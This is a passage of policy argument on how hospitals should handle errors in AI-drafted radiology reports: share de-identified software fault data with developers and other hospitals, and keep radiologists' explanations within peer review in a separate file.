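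The argument for secrecy is weaker for software, which has no reputation or career to protect, so disclosure won't make it less candid. Secrecy also does more harm, because a fault in one version affects every hospital that uses it. Suppose a fault affects one report in 1,000. A hospital that audits 500 reports a month will see it about once every two months and may dismiss it as a one-off. If 40 such hospitals pooled their results, they would see about 20 cases in the first month.

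On balance, hospitals should disclose what they learn about the software and protect what radiologists say about their own work. The easiest way to do this is to keep two files from the start. The first holds the software version, the AI draft, the selection method and the adjudicated error. The hospital removes the patient's identity from this file and shares it with the developer and other users. The second holds the signing radiologist's name and explanation, and stays within peer review. A lawyer should approve how the records are divided before the first case, because a hospital may not be able to separate them later if it has treated them all as peer review.

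The error rate of signed reports depends on both the software and the radiologist, so it belongs partly in each file. The hospital can publish the rate for the whole department, combining several months if a small department's figure would identify one person. Record-keeping should not delay the call to the clinician or the addendum, which are part of the patient's care.
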